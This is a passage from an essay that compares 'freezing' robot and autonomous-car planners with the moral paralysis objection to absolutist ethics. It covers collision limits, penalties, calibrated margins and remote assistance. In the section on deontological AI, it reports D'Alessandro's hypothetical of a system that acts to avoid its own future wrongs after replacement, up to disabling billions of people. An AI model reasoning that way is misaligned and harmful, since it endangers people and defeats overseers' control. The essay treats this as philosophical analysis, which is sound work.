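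Lawmakers in California have taken this approach. Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed in September 2026, will require companies to send a local technician when emergency officials ask for one, starting in July 2028. According to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a company can be fined up to $10,000 for each car that blocks emergency vehicles for more than 30 minutes after such a request. The penalty depends on how long the car blocks them, regardless of whether it did harm or allowed it. The 30-minute threshold is far too long for a patient in cardiac arrest.

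### Calling a remote human

Many operators supplement the fallback action by having the car ask a person for help. Senator Edward Markey (2026), who questioned seven companies about the practice, reports that remote staff generally don't drive the cars but offer guidance or approve what the software proposes. Asking for help gives a hesitating car an option besides crossing on its own estimate or standing still indefinitely. A person may also understand something the software doesn't, such as why every light in the street is out.

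The car still has to do something while it waits for remote help, and if it stops in a traffic lane, the problem of where to stop remains. The wait can also grow suddenly. Suppose that 20 people each need half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, they will usually keep up. If a power cut doubles that number to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request has to wait five minutes for its turn. Remote help works best when cars need it at different times, but in a disaster many cars need it at once, when it is most important to keep the roads clear.

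Smith, writing before the company had fully explained the stoppages, raised two further possibilities. A power cut could have taken down the wireless networks, so the cars couldn't contact staff for help. Or staff could have got through, but the cars' software rejected all their suggestions. A car that can reject suggestions exceeding its limits stays frozen even when staff have better judgement, but if staff can override those limits, their mistakes can send the car into danger.

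Senate Bill 1246 will require manufacturers to maintain enough communications capacity for the greatest number of remote sessions that could run at once, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that other California rules require companies to answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds and clear cars from an emergency zone within two minutes of an order.

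Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote staff. It describes an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a whole district as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. The cars will therefore cross more junctions without staff approval. Whether this makes them much less safe depends on how often staff used to refuse permission, and why. The companies Markey questioned would not disclose how often their remote staff intervene. The SFCTA records that Waymo also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars at a city hearing in March 2026.

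Handing the decision to a person also leaves the moral rule unstated. A remote worker viewing a dark junction through a car's cameras can't be sure that nobody will step out. If she approves the crossing and the car hits someone, she has helped to cause the injury, whereas if she hesitates and an ambulance is late, she may think she only allowed the delay. An employer who disciplines staff for collisions but not for long waits would encourage her to hesitate, and the car would stand still for much the same reason as before. To do the job, she needs to know how much risk she may accept and how much weight to give the harm caused by waiting.

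## How far the frozen robot matches the paralysed agent

In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, the engineers Gerdes and Thornton (2016) compare the two main parts of a robot's planner to two kinds of moral theory. A cost function, which adds up the advantages and drawbacks of each path, works like consequentialism, while a constraint, which rules a path out whatever its advantages, works like deontology. They would make avoiding pedestrians a constraint, because they think a planner that traded collisions against sharp turns of the wheel would obscure which matters more, even if it weighted a collision a million times more heavily. An absolutist has a similar reason for refusing to weigh a child's torture against a society's happiness.

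This comparison concerns the form of the rules. To tell whether freezing and moral paralysis are the same failure, we also need to ask why every option breaks those rules.

### One argument in two settings

Both failures fit the same argument, in which t is the highest risk that the rule allows:

1. An act is forbidden if its risk of hitting or wronging someone exceeds t.
2. In this setting, every way of moving exceeds t.
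3. Stopping does not exceed t, or the rule does not apply to it.
4. Therefore, only stopping is permitted.

| | Robot under a strict collision limit | Person under the zero-risk rule |
|---|---|---|
| Value of t | A number that designers choose, such as 0.01 or 0.3 | Zero |
| Why every way of moving exceeds t | The forecast shows no wide enough gap in this crowd at this moment | She can't be certain that any act is free of wrongdoing |
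| Why stopping is different | It passes the test, or designers exempt it | The rule covers what she does, not what she allows |

The two cases are most alike in step 1. Lee-Stronach calls a moral theory "Option Absolutism" if it forbids an act solely because of its possible outcomes and their probabilities, regardless of the alternatives. A strict collision limit has this form. Under a 1 per cent limit, a path with a 2 per cent risk is unacceptable even if every other path has a 50 per cent risk.

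### Only stillness, or nothing

Step 3 conflates two situations in which the robot behaves the same way. Suppose a robot with a 1 per cent risk limit can go left at a risk of 5 per cent, go right at 8 per cent, or stand still. If standing still has a risk of 0.5 per cent, only that option is acceptable. But if someone is walking backwards towards the robot, standing still might have a risk of 3 per cent, and then no option is acceptable. The robot stops in both cases, but its limit permits stopping only in the first.

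A planner that tests standing still along with every other option, and finds no acceptable path, has found that nothing is permitted. If standing still had passed, the planner would have had an acceptable path, though a useless one. The fallback action produces the same command in both situations. The dining-hall program set the speed to zero both when zero was the only speed within its limit and when no speed was, so a log of its speeds couldn't show which had happened.

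Stopping can be unsafe in practice. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes a robot in a corridor where approaching stretchers take up the full width. The stretchers move faster than the robot can, so retreating gives no lasting escape, and stopping leaves it in their path. Planners with a single built-in escape manoeuvre mostly fail here. The paper's own planner searches for nearby rooms and steers the robot into one until the stretchers have passed, whereas a planner that treated stopping as safe would not need to search for one.

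Engineers differ in how openly they address the possibility that no action is admissible. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), if none of the planner's proposed actions is admissible, "the system must act anyway". It first tries a safe stop. If that fails, it backs up to the last place where it had an admissible action, then searches again with more candidates, and finally asks a human to take over. The paper assumes that a safe stop is always available because designers check it in advance for every state in which the robot should operate. If they are right, the robot always has one permitted action, but a case like that of the stretchers could prove them wrong.

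*CoCoNav* drops that assumption. If the planned path fails its safety test, the program tries a set of alternatives that includes holding still, slowing down and braking while turning. If those fail too, the robot brakes in a straight stopping manoeuvre, but the program counts this as safe only if it passes the same test. Otherwise it records a moment at which it could certify no action, and these moments weaken its guarantee. Over a long run, the share of time that the robot spends too close to someone is at most

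δ + share of moments with an untracked pedestrian + share of moments with no certified action

plus a term that shrinks towards zero. Here δ is the target error rate for the forecasts. If δ is 5 per cent and the robot has no certified action for 10 per cent of the time, the guarantee allows it to be too close for 15 per cent of the time, even if it tracks everyone.

The planner in *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) has a different design but provides a similar warning. It can exceed a limit for a heavy penalty, and any excess shows that it could not meet the hard limits. The paper counts how often this happens.

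Philosophers also use "paralysis" for cases where every option is wrong and for cases where only one is permitted. In Huemer's example of the forgotten promise, every act is wrong, including staying in bed. Kagan's agent in the corner has one permitted option, which need not be staying still. Huemer also considers a donor who believes that one artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of relief for the poor. If any chance of a masterpiece takes priority, she must give everything to art schools, which requires her to act.

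A person whose theory forbids everything will still do something, since staying in bed is also a choice, but she can't use the theory to decide what. Designers can't leave a vehicle in that position. Gerdes and Thornton point out that designers have to program it to do more than find that no ideal action exists. They therefore need a second rule to set the fallback action. That rule doesn't follow from the collision limit and needs its own defence.

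### Why the robot needs a crowd to freeze

The standard paralysis objection sets t at zero. Robot designers already allow some risk, which is the solution many philosophers would suggest, but their robots still freeze. Step 2 is therefore a different kind of claim in the two cases. It follows almost automatically for the person because she is never certain, while for the robot it is an estimate about a particular crowd that can be wrong.

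It also explains why freezing depends on crowd density while the moral objection covers buying milk. Take the earlier case in which forecasts no longer contain any information about where people are, and a collision means coming within half a metre. The most crowded floor on which a robot may then stand depends on its limit:

| Collision limit | Most crowded floor allowed |
|---|---|
| 30% | One person per 2.2 square metres |
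| 1% | One person per 78 square metres |
| 0.01% | One person per 7,850 square metres |
| 0 | No people at all |

With the limit at 0.01 per cent, the robot needs more than a football pitch of space for each person. With the limit at zero, it can't stand anywhere a person might reach, and it is as badly off as Huemer's promiser. The robot's failure therefore depends on the density of people only because the limit is above zero, and this dependence is not a separate difference between the two failures.

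The robot's failure and the agent's failure support different conclusions. If a moral theory forbids nearly everything everyone does, most philosophers take that as a reason to reject the theory. But when a collision limit works in a quiet corridor and freezes the robot in a lunchtime crowd, the limit may only be wrong for crowds.

A moral threshold above zero can bring back paralysis as risks add up, as it did for the court that had to stop after 1,025 convictions. Robots avoid this because they keep no running total of risk. The planner of de Groot and colleagues limits the risk of a collision to 5 per cent over each four-second plan. An hour contains 900 four-second periods, so a robot that used its full allowance in every one would hit someone in about 45 of them. Replanning should keep the real number far lower, but the limit alone does not ensure this. The robot can keep moving all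 day partly because its rule leaves out earlier risks, and a moral theory could hardly excuse a person for that reason.

### Freezing without uncertainty

Most agents in the paralysis objection could act if they had perfect knowledge. Huemer's promiser would remember everything she had promised, and the zero-risk rule would forbid only the acts that really broke a promise. But the robot could sometimes freeze even without any uncertainty about outcomes. Trautman's proof suggests that people who don't make way can leave it no gap even if it knows exactly where they will walk.

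The moral counterpart of that robot is someone who has promised to be in two places at once. Her duties conflict even though she knows all the facts. Philosophers usually treat such conflicts as a separate problem for absolutism, since they arise without any risk.

One version of the paralysis objection still applies to an agent who knows every consequence of her actions. MacAskill and Mogensen expect a trip to the supermarket to cause hundreds of deaths over the centuries and to prevent about as many. If the driver could foresee all the deaths her trip would cause, she would know who the victims were rather than only how likely deaths were, and a constraint against causing deaths would apply to her more clearly. In this respect she resembles the robot more than Huemer's promiser does.

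### Freezing without a collision limit

Planners with no strict limit can also freeze. Trautman defines the freezing robot problem through rising costs rather than such a limit. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* measures freezing in robots that learn by trial and error, and attributes it to policies that have become too cautious.

The planner in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* chooses paths by cost. The share of trials in which it ran out of time rose from 7 to 59 per cent as the crowd got denser. The paper attributes the timeouts to the design of the cost function rather than to the classical freezing robot problem, which it treats as occurring only when no collision-free path exists. On Trautman and Krause's broader definition, which includes unnecessary manoeuvres, some of those timeouts could still count as freezing.

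A penalty for collisions can act like a limit on collision risk. Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 1 to each second of waiting and 1,000 to a collision, and looks seven seconds ahead. Waiting then has a penalty of 7, while crossing has an expected penalty of 1,000 times the collision risk, if we ignore the time it takes. The planner therefore crosses only when the risk is below 0.7 per cent, just as it would under a collision limit of that size. Seven seconds later it makes the same comparison, so in a steady crowd it could wait for ten minutes without ever counting more than seven seconds of delay.

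Looking further ahead would not solve the problem by itself. With the same weights that make a robot too timid over seven seconds, a planner that expected to wait ten minutes would count a penalty of 600 and accept any risk below 60 per cent, which is reckless.

Under Gerdes and Thornton's scheme, this planner is consequentialist, so moral constraints can't be the only source of freezing. The penalty of 1,000 does make the planner behave as if it had a constraint, so there is some basis for keeping the parallel by calling the penalty a constraint. But the planner can still compare a 2 per cent risk with a 50 per cent risk, which it couldn't do under a strict limit that rejects both.

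### Caution and clean hands

Critics usually object that the paralysed agent does too little good, not that she kills more people than she would by getting out of bed. If inaction really is exempt, she does nothing wrong by staying there, whatever happens to the people she could have helped.

Excessive caution sometimes made the robot less safe. In the dining hall, the planner that expected nobody to make way was the least safe of the planners that could steer, because it crept along the walls to avoid the crowd.

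This difference applies only to robots that keep moving. The program that hardly moved until the crowd thinned is much more like the agent in bed than the wall-hugging planner is, although a stationary robot on a public road can still block an ambulance. If standing still also exceeds the limit, neither the robot nor the agent has an option that stays within it.

### A bad rule or a bad forecast

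The case for calling freezing an instance of the moral problem rests on steps 1 and 3. Lee-Stronach proposes a condition he calls Moral Dominance, under which only the less wrongful of two otherwise equally good acts is permissible in a forced choice between them. He proves that Option Absolutism can't meet this condition if it permits some risky acts, forbids others and always gives a verdict. The theory treats any two acts over the threshold alike, so a forced choice between them counts as a dilemma.

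The proof does not depend on what the acts are or where the probabilities come from, so it also applies to a strict collision limit. If every path is over the limit, the limit provides no basis for choosing a 2 per cent risk over a 50 per cent one. Gerdes and Thornton reach the same conclusion from engineering. They describe a moral dilemma as a mathematically infeasible problem, and note that each constraint designers add makes one more likely. Better forecasts may make these dilemmas rarer, but they can't determine what the robot should do in those that remain.

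The case for calling freezing a modelling error depends on step 2. On this view the robot's rule is fine, but its model of the crowd is wrong. Trautman writes that the planner in the wall-hugging runs "essentially believes itself invisible". If a woman refused to walk down a busy pavement because she thought nobody would step aside for her, we would correct her view of other people, not her morals. The dining-hall results support this view, since planners that allowed for people's reactions had far fewer unsafe runs with the same robot in the same room.

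That evidence is incomplete because Trautman's team never gave joint prediction to the program with the strict 30 per cent limit. The planners that improved on the independent one instead weighed costs or probabilities across whole paths, so nobody knows whether better predictions about the crowd would have got the strict program moving. It could also only drive in a straight line, which left it few options whatever it predicted.

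A bad forecast can explain why every path appears to exceed the limit. It can also explain the dangerous detours, and why planners without a limit get stuck. The form of the rule explains why a planner, once it has rejected every path, can't choose among them and needs a separate fallback.

In principle, engineers could tell whether the forecast or the rule is at fault by giving a frozen planner the true probabilities, including how people would react to each of its movements. If some useful path then fell within the risk limit, the forecast was the problem. If none did, the rule was keeping the robot still, which might be right if every path were truly dangerous. The same correction would not help a person who follows the zero-risk rule. She is right that every act carries some risk, so the corrected probabilities would still be above zero.

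The frozen robot is a poor match for the usual paralysis objection, which requires a limit of zero and no mistake about the facts. It matches Lee-Stronach's dilemma much more closely, in which a fixed threshold rules out every option and gives no way to rank them. Many frozen robots probably reach that dilemma only because their forecasts are wrong.

### An AI that follows deontological principles

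The two cases would coincide if designers gave an AI system moral principles to act on. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that standard forms of deontology give little assurance that such a system would be safe.

D'Alessandro objects to designs in which the system follows its designers' preferred moral theory but also obeys absolute safety rules, such as "never kill people". The designers would still have to decide how these rules apply to risk. If the rules forbid any chance of serious harm, they forbid virtually every act, which leaves the system "unable to act at all". If the rules forbid only acts whose risk exceeds a threshold, they don't rank the acts above it. A system that had to cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction would then have no basis for choosing the thousand deaths.

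Neither the robot nor the paralysed agent has a permitted option, so we can't infer what the agent would do from its being "unable to act". Like the robot, it would do whatever its designers had chosen as a fallback, or whatever its software happened to produce if they had chosen none.

D'Alessandro gives a different reason why a system might prefer to stay still. If it accepted the assumptions behind MacAskill and Mogensen's Paralysis Argument, it might conclude that it should do as little as possible.

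The frozen robot might not stay inactive. People are likely to replace a system that ignores their requests. If the system regards its replacement as a later version of itself, and its principles require it to minimise its own future wrongs, it has a reason to act now. D'Alessandro imagines a system that thinks it wrong to create people who will suffer and expects its users to make it help settle other galaxies. It might decide to disable some ten billion living people to avoid helping to create 10²³ or more. A system that refused to commit any wrong, even to prevent worse ones, could still try to persuade people to stop having children.

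A person who reached this conclusion would probably take it as evidence against the theory. D'Alessandro thinks designers can't count on an AI system to do the same. His scenarios are possibilities, not predictions, and they involve a system that is both very capable and unusually faithful to one theory.

He also believes that the Paralysis Argument can be answered by the 2023 proposal that ties the constraint against doing harm to increased risk. Building that principle into the system would remove one reason for it to prefer inaction, but not the worry about creating new people, which depends only on the assumption that harms count for much more than benefits.

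Designers might also find that such a system kept switching itself off, and alter it to prevent this. D'Alessandro suggests that it might then have to take its next most choiceworthy action. This would reverse the dining-hall robot's fallback, which was to stop when no speed satisfied its rule. The altered system would have to act even when its principles required it to stop.

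## Relaxing the limit or choosing the least bad path

When better forecasts aren't enough to get a frozen robot moving, engineers have to change the rule. They can raise δ, turn the limit into a penalty, let the robot take the path that exceeds the limit least, or set its safety margins from its past forecasting errors. Each change has a counterpart in moral philosophy.

### Filtering first, then optimising

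A planner with a strict limit discards the paths that are too risky and takes the cheapest of the rest:

lowest J(path) among paths with P(collision) ≤ δ

Here J is the cost of travel, such as time or distance.

Barrington proposes a form of absolutism with the same structure, which he calls Filtered Maximization. The agent gives each possible outcome a "duty value", which is negative if she violates a duty in it. She then weights these values by their probabilities to get each act's expected duty value. She rules out every act whose expected duty value falls below a threshold, whatever its benefits, and picks the best of the rest. In his example a killing has a duty value of −10 million and the threshold is −1,000, so no benefit can justify more than a one-in-10,000 chance of killing someone.

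This filter accounts for how bad a violation would be. Barrington imagines a car that is no more likely to crash than any well-kept car, but whose battery runs the safety system for the world's nuclear weapons. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, so the filter excludes the car. A plain collision limit would allow the car because it depends only on how likely a crash is. For the same reason, a robot under such a limit treats brushing against someone's sleeve the same as knocking over a man with a walking frame.

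Barrington's agent also keeps counting the risks that pass the filter. If two cars both pass and one is safer at no extra cost, she takes the safer one. A planner that checks the limit and then minimises travel time alone would see no difference between a risk of 0.1 per cent and one of 0.9 per cent. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* closes this gap by adding two charges to the cost of a path at each step:

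w₁ × P(collision) + w₂ × (1 if P(collision) > δ, otherwise 0)

The w₁ penalty makes the robot prefer lower risks even below the limit. The w₂ penalty is so large that candidate paths over the limit barely affect the plan.

Filtered Maximization is a rule for how absolutists should handle risk, but an agent who follows it can still get stuck, as the robot does, when the filter removes every act. Barrington acknowledges that agents will then need some other procedure.

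### Raising the limit

A designer can replace δ with a larger number δ′, so that the rule becomes

P(collision) ≤ δ′, where δ′ > δ

More paths then qualify, though this can't help a robot that faces a gap narrower than its own body.

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions*, compared fixed limits with one that moves. They simulated a robot among five moving obstacles that made no effort to avoid it. Their limit requires the robot to be safe on average across the worst outcomes in the forecast, and a number β sets the share of outcomes that count as the worst. At 0.01 the average covers only the worst 1 per cent, while at 0.99 it covers nearly everything, so a higher β is laxer. The moving version recalculates β at every step:

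β = the smallest value, up to a cap, that leaves at least one acceptable movement

| Risk level | Runs with an acceptable movement at every step | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.01 | 68.9% | 0.7% | 68.1% |
| Fixed at 0.99 | 79.3% | 5.2% | 74.1% |
| Adjusted at each step | 100% | 5.8% | 91.7% |

The moving limit removed the dead ends, but the robot collided about eight times as often as under the strict limit. Part of that increase comes from runs that the strict limit had cut short before the robot could collide.

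More surprisingly, the permanently lax limit still led to dead ends in a fifth of the runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that a robot that is lax from the start can drive up close to an obstacle and then have no room left, while one that starts out strict turns away early and relaxes its limit only when it has to. If they are right, permanently raising δ is a poor way to unfreeze a robot.

When the obstacles moved exactly as forecast, adjusting β made no difference, and the method did better with a little noise than with none. This fits the earlier point that a limit of 99 per cent rejects the same paths as a limit of 1 per cent when nothing is uncertain.

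The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. Wang and colleagues set the permitted risk level at 0.5, which by itself ensures only that each movement is at least as likely to be safe as not.

A court that lowers its standard of proof makes the same kind of change. Suppose it convicts only when it is 99 per cent sure, finds that it can convict hardly anyone, and lowers the standard to 95 per cent. It might have a good reason, such as evidence that it had overestimated the harm of a wrongful fine. Designers might similarly learn that a light robot at walking pace rarely hurts the people it bumps into. But if the court lowers the standard only because it was acquitting too many people, then it protects defendants only as long as this doesn't lead to too many acquittals, and an absolutist adopted the constraint to prevent protection from depending on such conditions.

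### Putting a price on collisions

A penalty removes the limit altogether. The planner chooses the path with the lowest value of

J(path) + λ × P(collision)

where λ (lambda) is the price of a collision in the same units as J. If J is in seconds and λ is 1,000, the robot accepts an extra 0.1 per cent risk for each second it saves. Every path has a total, so the planner can always rank them.

Huemer's finite weight for a moral duty works in the same way and faces the same objection, that enough small benefits can justify a serious wrong. Suppose a delivery robot crosses a square 1,000 times a day and can save five seconds on each crossing. With λ at 1,000, it will accept up to 0.5 percentage points more risk of hitting someone each time. Over a day it could save 83 minutes and hit five more people, or one for every 17 minutes saved. An engineer who sets λ to 1,000 has accepted this trade-off,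 which few companies would put in a policy document.

Penalties can work well in practice. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* reports tests with 12 simulated pedestrians in a corridor six metres wide. A planner that steered around people's most likely positions and ignored uncertainty got through without a collision in 43 per cent of runs. The planner with the two penalties did so in 98 per cent and took less than a second longer on average. The planner of de Groot and colleagues, which brakes when it finds no acceptable path, succeeded in 96 per cent but took about a second and a half longer than the planner with the penalties. Some of this success was due to the simulated pedestrians, which were also avoiding the robot.

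Designers don't have to guess λ, the weight given to safety. In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, Li, Guo and Li (2026) derive it from a limit while the robot learns by trial and error. Each training run accumulates a safety cost of at most 3 per step, the value assigned to a collision. The program raises λ when the average cost of the worst 5 per cent of recent runs is above 8 and lowers it when the average is below 8. This limits how badly the worst runs go as a group, but the trained robot can still take a very risky path on a particular occasion.

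### Breaking the limit as little as possible

The least-violation rule, which engineers call minimum-violation planning, keeps the limit and adds an instruction for when no path meets it. The planner calculates

excess(path) = max(0, P(collision) − δ)

and takes the path with the smallest excess, using J only to choose between ties. If any path is acceptable, its excess is zero and the rule works like a strict limit. If none is, the robot takes the path with the lowest risk. Designers can also apply the rule to standing still, in which case the robot stops only when stopping is the least dangerous thing it can do.

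This deals with the forced choices in which a fixed threshold fails Lee-Stronach's Moral Dominance condition because it condemns both acts alike. He considers an absolutist who shifts the threshold to suit the situation, and replies that her theory then compares acts with one another, though it was supposed to judge each by itself. Wang and colleagues' moving limit is such a shift. To find the smallest β that leaves a movement open, the program must compare the available movements, so raising the limit just far enough comes close to the least-violation rule.

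Moral Dominance applies only when the two acts are otherwise equally good, whereas the least-violation rule applies even when they are not. If the limit is 1 per cent, for example, the rule requires choosing a ten-minute path with a 5.0 per cent risk over a ten-second path with a 5.1 per cent risk.

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) objects to this sort of verdict. He imagines two acts with an unacceptably high risk of killing someone, one of which is very slightly riskier but would also cure billions of headaches. He finds it "implausibly extreme" to insist on the smaller risk whatever benefits are lost. He proposes rounding the expected seriousness of the violation and choosing by benefits between acts that round to the same number. If the planner rounds risk to the nearest percentage point, both paths round to 5 percent and the robot takes the quick one.

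Rounding has the awkward result that no saving of time could justify a risk of 5.6 per cent over one of 5.4 per cent, because the two round to different numbers. Barrington accepts this, since a theory that always let benefits justify a little more risk would no longer be absolutist. Wang and colleagues' program has a similar feature for practical reasons. It tests a finite list of values for β, so movements that differ only slightly in risk will often qualify at the same level, and the program then picks the one closest to the robot's planned movement.

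Engineers also have to decide what counts as breaking the limit least. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* applies its large fixed penalty to every step above the limit, so a robot that is already over it tries to get back under in as few steps as possible. With a limit of 5 per cent and a large enough penalty, this planner would choose one step at 40 per cent over three steps at 6 per cent. If the steps are independent, the three together carry a risk of only 17 per cent, so the planner would break its limit fewer times but take more than twice the risk. A person who must break either one important promise or three trivial ones faces the same choice about what to minimise.

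### Limits calibrated from data

Conformal prediction starts from a record of how wrong the forecasts have been. An engineer collects n past errors, each the distance between where the program expected a person to be and where that person went. She then chooses a failure rate α and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The safety margin is the error at position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

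With 99 errors and an α of 5 per cent, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 60 centimetres, the program draws a circle of that radius around each forecast position, and the robot stays far enough away not to touch anyone inside the circle.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*. If the next error comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 95th. The proof does not assume that errors follow a bell curve, but it does require future pedestrians to be like those in the record, and people may walk differently when a robot is coming towards them. Huang and colleagues therefore simulate how people would react to the robot's current plan, recalculate the margins and plan again.

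The moral counterpart is a duty to know how reliable one's judgement is. A juror who says she is 95 per cent sure should be wrong about one time in twenty, and a court could check whether its jurors meet that standard. The court would still have to decide how many innocent people it may convict. Likewise, conformal prediction makes the planner's estimate of risk more reliable, but the designer still has to choose α.

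Evidence that calibrated margins reduce freezing is mixed. *CoCoNav* shows that they can cause it. One planner in its tests treated the calibrated regions as areas the robot must never enter. Its calibration method enlarged these regions when forecasts were bad, sometimes without any upper bound, until no path was left. With eight simulated pedestrians walking towards the robot, this planner failed to reach the goal in time in all ten trials and took 102 seconds on average. CoCoNav succeeded in nine of ten trials and averaged 39 seconds.

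CoCoNav uses its calibrated regions as penalties while it searches for a path, then checks the finished plan against them. In a separate test, its designers compared this with other ways of using the regions and found that how strictly the planner enforced them had the largest effect on speed. The robot needed 47 seconds when very high penalties made the regions almost rigid, 27 with ordinary penalties and no check, and 29 with ordinary penalties and the check. The check increased the average closest distance to a pedestrian from 52 to 56 centimetres, a small difference for so few trials. The full version still had a collision in 20 per cent of these runs.

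Li and colleagues instead changed the shape of the regions from circles to ellipses. Forecasts may go wrong mainly in one direction, for example because a person speeds up or slows down, and a circle large enough to cover those errors also blocks a lot of floor to either side. Stretching the ellipses in the direction of the usual errors cut the average area by 60 per cent, from 0.89 to 0.35 square metres.

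They then simulated crowds unlike those in training. In one test, 11 or 12 people crossed the robot's route at nearly twice its top speed. Timeouts fell from 2.6 per cent with an earlier planner that used circles to 1.0 per cent with calibrated ellipses, and collisions fell from 26.8 to 21.4 per cent. The new training method explains some of the improvement, since circles with that method had collisions in 25.5 per cent of runs. In the two other unfamiliar crowds timeouts hardly changed, and in familiar ones neither planner timed out. Calibrated ellipses therefore made a robot that seldom froze somewhat less likely to hit people, but these tests provide little evidence about robots that freeze often.

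Even then, the regions missed their target of containing the person's true position 90 per cent of the time. In the crossing crowd, the ellipses contained it 81 per cent of the time one step ahead, and the circles 77 per cent. Ten seconds into the runs, those rates were 74 and 52 per cent. Li and colleagues had capped the size of the regions, and they note that the guarantee no longer holds once the cap takes effect. A cap keeps the regions from covering the whole floor, but it also implicitly raises the limit when the forecasts are worst.

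Huang and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Among ten simulated people, the robot reached its goal in 11.3 seconds on average with margins that covered 82 per cent of forecast paths, and in 13.0 seconds with another method's margins, which covered 96 per cent. They acknowledge that very high coverage can leave the robot with no workable plan. It then reuses its last plan, which has no guarantee after five steps, or 1.25 seconds.

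### One per cent of what?

A limit can look strict and permit a great deal if it applies to small enough pieces. Suppose a robot must keep its risk of hitting any one person below 1 per cent, and its path has a 0.9 per cent chance of hitting each of ten people. All ten pass. If the risks are independent, the chance of hitting at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.009)¹⁰ = 8.6 per cent

With 50 people it would be 36 per cent, and the path would still be acceptable.

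Barrington's missile example has the same fault, since Doris is permitted to fire only because her risk is split between two buildings. He points out that any risk, however large, will pass such a test if the agent can divide it finely enough. A per-person limit applies to each person's risk but not to the total, so a large risk can pass when it is spread across a crowd, just as Doris's does when it is split between two buildings.

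The philosophers defend per-person thresholds on the ground that each person can object only to her own risk. This defence suits a quiet street better than a station concourse, where the operator can be nearly certain that somebody will get hurt. But if designers apply the same percentage to the total risk instead, the robot will freeze more often. To keep the combined risk to ten people below 1 per cent, it could impose only about 0.1 per cent on each, which is ten times stricter than a per-person limit of 1 per cent.

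The same problem arises across time steps. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* allows a 5 per cent risk of collision at each of 20 steps. If those risks were independent, a plan that used the full allowance would have a 64 per cent chance of a collision. The true figure would be lower, because someone who is in the way at one step is usually in the way at the next.

Huang and colleagues do cover all people and steps at once, and their guarantee shows how quickly the pieces add up. For N people and T steps, the chance that the robot hits nobody is at least

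1 − αNT

With α at 5 per cent, ten people and five steps, this comes to −1.5, which guarantees nothing. Their robot still reached its goal without a collision in at least 96 of every 100 tests at that crowd size, far more often than the formula guarantees. To guarantee 95 per cent, they would have to set α at 0.1 per cent. That requires at least 999 past errors, and with exactly 999 the margin would equal the largest error.

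Replanning divides risk even more finely, because the robot makes a new decision several times a second. Barrington worries about a person who splits one certain killing into many acts that each have a small chance of killing, and suggests judging her later acts more strictly once she has taken the earlier risks. A robot that followed this advice all day would become increasingly cautious and finally stop, like the court that had used up its allowance of wrongful convictions. Designers could instead restart the running total of risk for each trip or each crowd. That would account for the risks that build up during one crossing without making the limit stricter in the afternoon because of the morning's trips.

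### Who chooses the number

In the published work, engineers choose δ, and some, like Trautman's team, choose a value because it works. Nobody asks the people who share the floor with the robot, and they usually can't find out its value.

A faster delivery robot saves its owner money and brings customers their parcels sooner, but it gives passers-by a slightly higher chance of a bruised shin. Sometimes the people at risk also benefit. A blind person with a guide robot gains from its speed and shares the danger, and hospital patients may benefit from a robot that brings their medicine on time. Traffic looks fairer because drivers who accept its risks also impose similar risks on one another, whereas a pedestrian imposes no comparable risk on the owner of a delivery robot.

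Correctly calibrated margins can also be unfair, because the calibration may hold only on average. Margins that cover 95 per cent of all forecasts might cover 99 per cent for nine people in ten and only 59 per cent for the tenth. If the tenth is a small child or someone with an unsteady walk, the person least able to jump aside would have the least protection.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp directly address how risk is distributed in their ethical planner for automated cars. For each candidate path, the planner estimates the risk to every road user as the probability of a collision multiplied by the likely harm. It then combines several principles: keep the total risk low, give priority to whoever would be worst off, treat people equally, and take account of who is responsible for the danger. It also applies a maximum acceptable risk.

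These principles can conflict. Suppose one path gives a cyclist 3 units of risk and the car's passenger 1, while another gives each of them 2.5. The first has the lower total, 4 against 5. The second is more equal and also better for the person who faces the greater risk. The planner resolves such conflicts with weights, so someone has to decide how much extra total risk to accept for a more equal split. If the planner penalizes only total risk, that decision is still made but goes unnoticed, because the planner always chooses the first path, which is worse for the cyclist.

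This approach fits a car better than a delivery robot because a car has passengers who can take on some of the risk. A robot carrying parcels can only shift risk from one bystander to another or slow down. Distributing the risk fairly among bystanders doesn't settle whether any of them should bear it for faster deliveries.

A public authority could set δ, as it sets speed limits, but it would do better to limit the injuries and collisions that robots actually cause per thousand crossings. P(collision) is each planner's own estimate, so two companies with the same δ could impose very different risks, and a company could comply by making its forecasts more optimistic. The authority should also require companies to report how often their robots block the way.

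## Relying on people to make way

A person can get through a gap narrower than her shoulders if the people on either side shift a little. A robot can do the same if its planner predicts how people will respond to it. The robot then depends on strangers making way for it, and its designers need a reason to think that they should.

### Forecasting the robot and the crowd together

Trautman calls his version of joint prediction interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process treats a whole path as one random curve and gives a probability to each curve that someone might follow. The program makes a separate forecast of this kind for each person and one for the robot. It multiplies the forecasts together, along with a term that makes near-collisions unlikely:

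ψ = ∏ (1 − α exp(−d²/2h²))

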